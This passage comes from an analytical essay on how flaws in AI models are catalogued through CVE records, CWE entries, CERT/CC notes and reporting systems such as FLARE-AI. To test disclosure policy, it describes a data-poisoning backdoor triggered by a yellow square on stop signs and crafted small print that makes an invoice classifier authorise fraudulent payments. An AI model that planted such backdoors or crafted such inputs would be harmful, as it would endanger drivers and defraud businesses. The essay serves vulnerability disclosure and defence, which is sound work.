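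Much therefore depends on what NVIDIA means by a model's "intended inference function". It writes that a fooled classifier "applies its parameters as trained", but so does a poisoned model. If the function is only to apply the parameters, no model can ever fail, and NVIDIA has no grounds for treating poisoning as an exception. If the function is to read road signs, the fooled classifier has failed. The question about usefulness to users is a better test because it distinguishes a fault in one model from a fault in all of them.

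NVIDIA also describes the CVE list as a way of tracking "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but under the current rules, the lack of a fix is not a reason to refuse an ID.

NVIDIA has an interest in the answer because it publishes both models, such as the Nemotron family of language models, and software for running models. Its rule isn't purely self-serving, since its software could still receive CVE IDs even though its models would not. But the rule would make a developer who downloads one of NVIDIA's models responsible for most of what attackers do to that model. NVIDIA ends the article by inviting reports of vulnerabilities in "any NVIDIA product" but doesn't explain whether that includes models.

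### The CVE Program's draft playbook

The CVE Program has been working on its own answer since 2024. Its AI Working Group planned a series of blog posts on which AI flaws were in scope (CVE Program, 2024) and published the second in February 2025. It then began a longer guide called the AI Playbook and had scheduled a review of the first draft for 12 May 2025.

The group presented a draft playbook to the CVE Program's board on 1 October 2025, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The playbook is meant to show organisations that release products containing AI when a flaw should get a CVE ID. The draft concentrates on prompt injection and on model deserialisation, the step in which a program turns a stored model file back into something it can run. Some file formats let an attacker put code in the file that runs during this step.

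The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. This agrees with NVIDIA about where to look first, but "most" allows for exceptions. The program's rules also allow for them, since the 2024 revision made the rules technology-neutral. According to notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop, the program's presenters told CNAs that it was "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

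It is unclear whether the program published the playbook. In October 2025 the board was still considering whether to release it as a white paper or a blog post, and members wanted more precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. The playbook does not appear in the CVE Program's minutes for 29 October 2025 or 7 January 2026. The 29 October minutes list AI-related vulnerabilities among the topics that needed deeper coverage at the next workshop. In January the board discussed a dispute between two CNAs over whether something was a vulnerability, and some members observed that such decisions are hard when the existing guidance does not clearly cover the case. The program held a forum on AI in July 2026, but its subject was the use of AI to find vulnerabilities.

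### Reporting flaws instead of vulnerabilities

Another approach is to give faults in models their own reporting system. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out that the usual definition of a vulnerability leaves out problems such as bias, and that CNAs lack precedents for attacks on models. For example, a flaw in Proofpoint's spam filter got a CVE ID, but a way past Cylance's malware detector did not, although CERT/CC published a note about it.

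They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Both would appear in the model card, which many publishers already release with a model. The intent is what the model is for and how well it should work. The scope sets out the model's limits, including known problems that the publisher cannot or does not plan to fix within a year.

In one example, the publisher of a malware detector promises to miss no more than one malicious file in ten for any customer with more than 100 computers. A single missed file would not show a flaw, but missing 300 of a customer's 1,000 malicious files probably would. The customer would submit the files and the detector's answers so that the publisher could reproduce the result. If the publisher objected that the customer had picked unusually difficult files, an independent panel could ask for the publisher's own data and examine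 them without making them public.

This works well for a promise expressed as a percentage, because the publisher has to state the rate and the conditions in advance. It also avoids the argument over security policies, since a flaw need not involve security.

The weak point is that publishers write their own cards. In another of the examples, the publisher states that its detector is vulnerable to packing, which means compressing a program so that its contents look different, and that it has no plans to deal with this. An attacker would start with packing, yet the publisher could reject any report about it as out of scope. Cattell and colleagues would widen the scope when many people use a model for something its publisher did not plan for, but they set no threshold, and the wider scope would not help with a problem the publisher has openly excluded.

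A publisher that claims less about its model can be held responsible for fewer flaws. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the sparse card for a Mistral model, which Mistral intended for other developers to build on. The same harmful answer could be a flaw in Llama 2 but not in the Mistral model. That is reasonable for a model that nobody should use without further work, but it gives publishers a reason to keep their cards short.

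### A model with a planted backdoor

These positions are better tested on particular models than on models in general. Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred pictures into the training data for a road-sign classifier. Each picture shows a stop sign with a small yellow square on it but is labelled as a speed limit sign. The network learns to respond to the square and otherwise works normally, so its score on ordinary test pictures doesn't reveal the problem. Anyone who knows about the square can put one on a real stop sign to trigger the error.

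This is the one case in which NVIDIA thinks an ID for a model may be worthwhile. The backdoor works every time, it is in specific files, and classifiers trained on clean data do not have it. Users who learned which version was affected could delete it and install a clean one. Cattell and colleagues would also count the backdoor as a flaw, since no publisher would list it as intended behavior.

A CNA could treat a poisoned version of a model like a backdoored version of ordinary software. In 2024, someone hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. The CVE list records it as CVE-2024-3094, affecting versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and users responded by returning to an earlier version.

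NVIDIA would still prefer to handle most poisoning through the supply chain, by checking where data and models come from and whether anyone has tampered with them. Checking the publisher's signature can reveal that an attacker swapped the model file after its release, but not that poisoned pictures reached the publisher before training, because the publisher will then sign the poisoned model. Better records of where the data came from might prevent that, but once it has happened, somebody has to announce which versions are bad, which is what the CVE list is for.

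A model that its own creator poisoned and uploaded under a misleading name is malware rather than a vulnerable product, and the repository should remove it.

Modified copies are a harder problem. If a developer trains the poisoned classifier further on another country's signs, the backdoor may survive, but the new file will have different parameters, so a scanner that searches for the original will not find it. A CVE ID would help only if the developer had recorded which model they started from. Spring and colleagues noted in 2020 that organisations often left models off their lists of assets.

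### A flaw that a new version cures

Apple's first Face ID flaw, which the company fixed by improving its models, is the clearest real example. Spring and colleagues mention it as a possible instance of their scenario. NVIDIA could accept the CVE ID without difficulty, because the record lists Apple's phones as the product, and Apple supplies the camera, operating system and networks together.

A publisher may release a model for download on its own, rather than as part of a device such as a phone. Suppose version 1.0 of a downloadable language model can recite a patient's medical record that got into the training data by mistake. The publisher retrains the model without the record and releases version 1.1.

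NVIDIA regards leaks of training data as expected behaviour and recommends system-level countermeasures, such as monitoring queries or differential privacy. Monitoring doesn't help here, because anyone who downloads version 1.0 can query it in private as often as they like. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a result. The publisher of a downloadable model has to apply it during training, which changes the model rather than the application.

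The answer to NVIDIA's question about usefulness is yes in this case. Vendors with version 1.0 in their products would learn from an ID for the model that they should move to version 1.1, and rival models do not contain the record. A new version cannot recall the copies that people already have, so a CNA might object, and be partly right, that the data leaked on the day the publisher released the file and that this is a past incident, not a vulnerability. But a clinic that offers version 1.0 through its chatbot is still exposing the patient to more strangers every day, and it can stop by updating.

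Many companies offer their models only as online services. Cattell and colleagues note that users of these services usually cannot see which version is running, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a fault after it is repaired. A CVE record can identify the affected model by dates instead of version numbers, but this does not let outsiders confirm that the fault existed. Their proposal that the reporting system keep the examples from each accepted report and run them again on later versions is more useful, because retraining can bring an old fault back. Passing this check would show only that the model handles the reported examples, and an attacker could look for new ones.

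### A flaw that every rival shares

NVIDIA's argument would be strongest if a printed pattern hid its wearer from every person detector on the market. A customer who learned that one detector was affected would gain nothing by switching to another, and the publisher would have no repaired version to offer.

In September 2026, the CVE Board reaffirmed that separately identifiable vulnerabilities should have separate IDs, and arranged a vote on changing "should" to "must" in the relevant rules (*CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Each publisher would have to retrain its own detector, so the fixes are independent. Twenty detectors would therefore need twenty records with nearly the same text and no fixed version in any of them. A single ID for all the detectors would avoid some of this repetition.

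Under flaw disclosure, each publisher could list the weakness as a known limit of its model, and further reports of it would be out of scope. Buyers would see the warning in the model card before choosing a detector, which is better than learning of the weakness after a scanner flags it.

Sometimes, though, competing products share a flaw because they were built from the same model. If twenty companies built their detectors by further training one published model, and the weakness came from that model, a single report to its publisher is the efficient way to reach them all. The twenty products may still need separate repairs, but with a single ID for the original model, their developers would know where to look. It is worth checking how the affected models are related before attributing a flaw to a whole technology.

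Competing models can also share a flaw to very different degrees, as the RobustBench scores show. A CVE record would list both the weakest and the strongest model as affected, so a published test is more useful to a buyer. But if most publishers train their detectors to resist the pattern and one does not, the remaining weakness is particular to that detector. Its users can switch to a better one, and they can reasonably ask its publisher for a new version.

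## What the choice of label does to advisories and identifiers

A factory operator has to learn that a person detector is weak before replacing it with a better one. How the operator finds out depends largely on how the flaw is recorded. Scanners, inventories and patching deadlines use CVE IDs, and much of that process runs without anyone reading the record. A CWE entry affects products only if the people who design and review them use it.

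### What a CVE ID sets in motion

Spring and colleagues concluded that security teams respond to CVE IDs more than to vulnerabilities as such. They use Apache version 2.2.31 as their example. A scanner might detect that version on a web server, match it to CVE-2017-9788 and add an item to the security team's list of work. Spring and colleagues knew of one exception, website owners, who label some problems with CWE or OWASP categories.

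CVE IDs also connect records that different organisations keep. The hospital's inventory lists the software on each machine, and a vendor may supply a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside its product. If a flaw in one of those components gets a CVE ID, the hospital can search both lists for the component. A buyer can also use CVE IDs in a contract, for example by requiring a supplier to repair within 60 days any flaw that has one, because both sides can check whether the supplier has done so.

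These connections often fail even for ordinary software. At a forum in July (CVE Program, 2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match a flaw to the products that contain it. Customers then have to sort out false alarms by hand. Ray Carney of Tenable, which makes scanners, pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should fix it first.

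US federal agencies' patching duties depend on CVE IDs. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced two older directives. An agency must consider whether the affected system is open to the public, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. The deadline is 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site iThome. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to comply fully.

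Under CISA's *BOD 26-04*, agencies look up flaws in the catalogue by CVE ID. A flaw with only a CWE entry therefore cannot be in the catalogue, even if attackers are exploiting it. Agencies also had 60 days to base their patching decisions on CVE and catalogue data, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*.

### An ID that no scanner finds and no patch closes

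Suppose the CVE list had an ID for gradient descent, and a hospital used an X-ray classifier, a dictation program and a spam filter that all contained neural networks. The hospital's vulnerability scanner would report nothing, because no product is called "gradient descent". A manager could easily conclude that the hospital was unaffected, so the ID might do more harm than having none.

The security team could instead ask each vendor how it trained its model and add the answers to the inventory. Spring and colleagues expected such manual work to be necessary for at least the medium term. They thought that whether it would be acceptable depended on how many vulnerable systems there were and how often people attacked them.

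*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a database of AI vulnerabilities supported by an AI bill of materials, a structured description of the models in a product. If vendors recorded their training methods in the bill of materials, a scanner could find all three of the hospital's systems.

The hospital would then have three open items and no way to close them. It could wait for the next version of the X-ray software, but that version would almost certainly contain another network trained by gradient descent. Switching to a product with a different learning method would remove the ID without removing the flaw. The hospital could formally accept the risk, but it would have to do so again for each new product. After a few years, the staff would probably ignore the ID wherever it appeared.

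Federal rules are now less strict than CERT/CC's analysts had reason to expect in 2020. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that agencies can put off fixing some low-risk flaws until a system's next scheduled major upgrade. An ID for gradient descent would be less likely to leave an agency with an overdue item. But the upgrade would not resolve that item, so the agency would only postpone the problem.

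Vendors could reduce the number of open items with VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a format in which a supplier can state that its product contains a flawed component but is not affected. The maker of the biscuit sorter, for example, could use it to explain that outsiders cannot reach the camera. Every other vendor would have to make the same assessment of its own product. They would then be looking for vulnerabilities product by product, and the ID for the algorithm would have added little.

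### Why a weakness entry may prompt nobody to act

Developers use CWE before a product ships. A course on secure programming can take its examples from the list, and tools that examine source code often report problems by CWE number. For a buffer overflow, such a tool can point to the line that copies too much data.

CWE-1039 describes a weakness that has no faulty line of code, so the entry is most useful in a design review, where reviewers can ask what the product would do if someone deliberately caused the model to make a mistake.

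Once a product is on sale, a CWE entry doesn't require anyone to act. Customers can't scan for it or use it to find out which products have the weakness, and vendors don't receive a report they have to answer. CWE-1039 had existed for seven years before Microsoft used it for Windows Hello, and customers installed an update because of the CVE record and Microsoft's advisory.

In the Stanford working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto write that too many organisations adopting machine learning are "oblivious" to its vulnerabilities. They think extending vulnerability disclosure and management to these systems would raise awareness of the problem. An entry that developers consult voluntarily is unlikely to reach organisations that do not know they have a problem.

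It would be unfair to judge CWE only by the small number of CVE records under an entry, because that number is very weak evidence of how many flaws the entry has prevented. If a design team reads CWE-1039 and adds a second check, the vulnerability never exists and no CVE record is created.

### Advisories with and without vendors

A CERT/CC vulnerability note can be about a whole technology. CERT/CC explains that the vendor section of VU#425163 is empty because the information is "generic and does not describe any specific instance" of the problem. It therefore notified no vendors.

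The note is still useful. It describes how an attacker who chooses an audio clip can also choose what dictation software transcribes, which a buyer might not expect. CERT/CC also names three free collections of attacks and defences that developers can use to test their own models: Cleverhans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit. A customer could ask a vendor whether it has run these tests.

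Readers of advice this general must work out most of the fix themselves. An operator could change the sensor, for example, or the software before or after the model, but needs to know the product and the attack to choose.

The empty vendor section also means that no vendor had to reply. CERT/CC mentions Tesla's Autopilot as an example but does not list Tesla as a vendor, so a driver who read the note would not learn that Tesla disagreed, or why.

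By contrast, CERT/CC named the vendors in its 2025 note on jailbreaks and published DeepSeek's objection, and readers could see which companies had not provided a statement. This puts useful pressure on vendors, since a customer can ask a named company why it did not answer. But the note was vague about what the vendors had changed, so customers could not tell whether the service they used had a fix.

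Naming vendors also lets CERT/CC contact them before publication so they can prepare a fix. This would have helped little with VU#425163, because the attacks were already public and no vendor had a complete fix. The generic format was a reasonable choice for the general warning. But for the road stickers, CERT/CC had a named product and a demonstrated attack, which would have been enough for a separate note with space for Tesla's reply.

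### One flaw as three records

In an invented example, a company called Tallowby sells Tallowby Sorter, which reads and labels documents that arrive by email. If the program labels an invoice "routine" and the amount is below €2,000, it pays the invoice automatically. A researcher finds that a certain block of small print at the foot of an invoice makes the classifier choose "routine". The classifier gives that label to 92 of 100 fraudulent invoices with the small print, compared with 3 of 100 without it. A person who saw the text would not find it suspicious.

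As a weakness entry, the flaw might read like this:

> *Sensitive Action Based Only on a Document Classifier's Label.* The product uses a classifier to label documents from outside sources and performs a sensitive action based on the label without an independent check. An attacker can add text to a document to make the classifier choose the wrong label. Developers introduce this weakness during design, when they decide what a label can trigger. Consequences can include unauthorised payments. Developers should require a check that does not depend on the document's text, and should test the classifier on altered documents.

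MITRE could add this as the first Base weakness under CWE-1039. The entry would help anyone who builds a similar product, but a Tallowby customer could read it without realising that it applies to them.

A vulnerability note would be about the product:

> *Tallowby Sorter pays fraudulent invoices that contain crafted text.* An attacker can email an invoice to a company that uses Tallowby Sorter 4.0, 4.1 or 4.2 and receive a payment that nobody approved. Customers should install version 4.3, which asks a person to approve the first payment to any new bank account. Customers who cannot update should switch off automatic payment. Tallowby confirmed the problem. CERT/CC also contacted two companies that sell similar products and has received no reply.

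The CVE record would be shorter and more rigid:

> Vendor: Tallowby. Product: Tallowby Sorter. Affected versions: 4.0 up to, but not including, 4.3. Weakness: CWE-1039. Description: An attacker can obtain a payment without approval by emailing an invoice that contains crafted text. Reference: Tallowby's advisory.

| Information | Weakness entry | Vulnerability note | CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
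| Product and affected versions | Only through an example | Yes, but CERT/CC can leave them out | Yes, and a product is compulsory |
| How developers come to make the mistake | Yes | Possible | Only through the CWE number |
| How to avoid it in a new product | Yes | Possible | Not normally |
| What customers should do now | No | Yes | Optional |
| The vendor's own account | No | Yes | Usually through a link |
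| Other vendors that may have the flaw | No | Yes, with their replies | Not until someone confirms that they are affected |

These records can coexist, and each can refer to the other two. A scanner would use the CVE record to find the forty machines running version 4.2, and whoever decides whether to switch off automatic payment would read the note.

Version 4.3 closes the CVE item because a fooled classifier can no longer release money, which was the vulnerability. The small print still fools the classifier.

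If the researcher had shown that the small print fools every document classifier on the market, but had not identified a product that acts on the label, the weakness entry would stay the same. CERT/CC could publish a generic note like VU#425163, but a CNA would have no affected product to put in a CVE record. If instead Tallowby Sorter only highlighted suspicious invoices for an accountant who approves every payment, a CNA would probably treat the small print as a way around imperfect detection and refuse to assign an ID. Tallowby's customers would still want to know about the small print, and could learn about it from a vulnerability note.

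### AI flaws in the CVE list from 2021 to 2025

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. These were too many to read by hand, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents on an actor-critic pattern, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system sorted the records into three categories, then sorted the adversarial ones further using NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

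| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not about AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain: ordinary flaws in the software that AI products rely on | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: attacks on the behaviour of the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

Two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore concern ordinary flaws, like the buffer overflow in TensorFlow. Maugeri found that efforts to disclose adversarial flaws increased from 2024 onwards, but some kinds of attack in NIST's taxonomy still had little coverage.

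The number of adversarial records is uncertain because the category is small. If the system had wrongly put one in 500 of the unrelated records into it, about 250 of the 670 would be mistakes. CVE descriptions can also be too short for anyone to classify reliably, as the one-sentence description about Windows Hello shows. Maugeri recommends adding the full advisories and related CWE entries to the data.

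The CWE entries for adversarial inputs, unvalidated output and prompt injection have only about 25 CVE records between them, far fewer than Maugeri's figure. Even if that figure is twice the true one, most adversarial flaws must have another CWE label or none. A security team that searches the CVE list for those three CWE numbers will miss nearly all of them.

Other counts vary just as widely. *The AI Factor*, a page by the security vendor Black Kite, cites Trend Micro research that found more than 2,100 AI-related records in 2025 alone, or 4.42% of that year's total. Maugeri found about 2,000 in almost five years. Some of the gap may reflect real growth, but Trend Micro and Maugeri evidently define "AI-related" differently. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, write that the CVE list contains only two records related to machine learning. That is too low, since Apple's Face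 ID accounts for two and Windows Hello for a third.

None of these figures measures how many AI flaws people have found. The gradient descent note and the 2025 jailbreak note have no CVE IDs, so they are not in any count of CVE records.

### FLARE-AI

Many flaws never reach an organisation that could give them an identifier. Longpre and Appel wrote in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025) that researchers often keep flaws to themselves, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They announced a proposal for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, rewards for reports, and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected.

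The form became FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website that appeared in July 2026. Longpre and colleagues first compared twelve existing reporting systems. Four accepted reports only about the operator's own products, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two included a question about whether the flaw was already public, although the people who receive reports consider this essential for deciding what to handle first. Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including CERT/CC, MITRE, OpenAI and Anthropic.

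FLARE-AI begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The site does not accept reports of such material and directs people to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. For the Tallowby flaw, the researcher would answer that it had caused no harm yet but a criminal could use it, and the site would prepare a vulnerability report. A full report can have up to thirty fields, but only six are required.

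The finished report is a machine-readable file with separate fields for the system's name and version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the policy it violates. The reporter can just download it or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. A researcher who found a jailbreak that works on eight chat services would not have to fill in a separate form for each company.

FLARE-AI also avoids the argument over what counts as a vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in nearly the same words CERT/CC uses to define a vulnerability, but the policy it violates can concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security, so a jailbreak easily qualifies as a flaw. Their definition of a vulnerability, "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", is closer to what MITRE calls a weakness, so a report marked "vulnerability" on FLARE-AI may not meet the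 CVE Program's definition.

A researcher can submit a flaw through FLARE-AI without first choosing a label for it, because the people who review the report make that decision. FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the web platform where CERT/CC works on unpublished flaws with the people who found them and the vendors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the SEI's AI security response team review the reports and, where they think it justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the response team, said the staff can issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes.

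CISA used VINCE too until 17 September 2026, when it moved to its own platform, VINCE-NT. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations should now use VINCE-NT for anything they submit to CISA. CISA also replaced some terms, including "product", which is now "component". A trained model is easier to call a component than a product, but the CVE rules still require a Product.

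Some of the experts' objections apply to any reporting form. Academic researchers doubted that outsiders could tell whether a flaw came from the training data or from the instructions a company gives its model. FLARE-AI asks about the cause and uses the answer to suggest a CWE category, so for a closed model that category may be a guess. Security researchers warned that people would submit the same flaw many times with slightly different prompts. The example report that Longpre and colleagues published has its own random identifier. If every report gets one, two reports of the same flaw will have different identifiers, and recipients will have to notice that they are duplicates.

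It is too early to know whether FLARE-AI works. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the site was running as a demonstration when the team announced it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for later the flaws that spread when developers build new models from an existing one, where a single report could help the most companies.

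The non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which has its own identifiers. AVID keeps reports separate from vulnerabilities, so several reports, including duplicates, can belong to one vulnerability. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists AVID's 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The same survey describes AVID as covering only flaws from the development of AI systems, not those that arise in use.

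An AVID number can cover problems that the CVE rules exclude, and researchers can cite it in papers. But federal agencies do not have to act on it, and vulnerability scanners do not normally look for it. If an AVID entry describes an exploitable flaw in a named product, someone still needs to request a CVE ID before most security teams will hear of the flaw.
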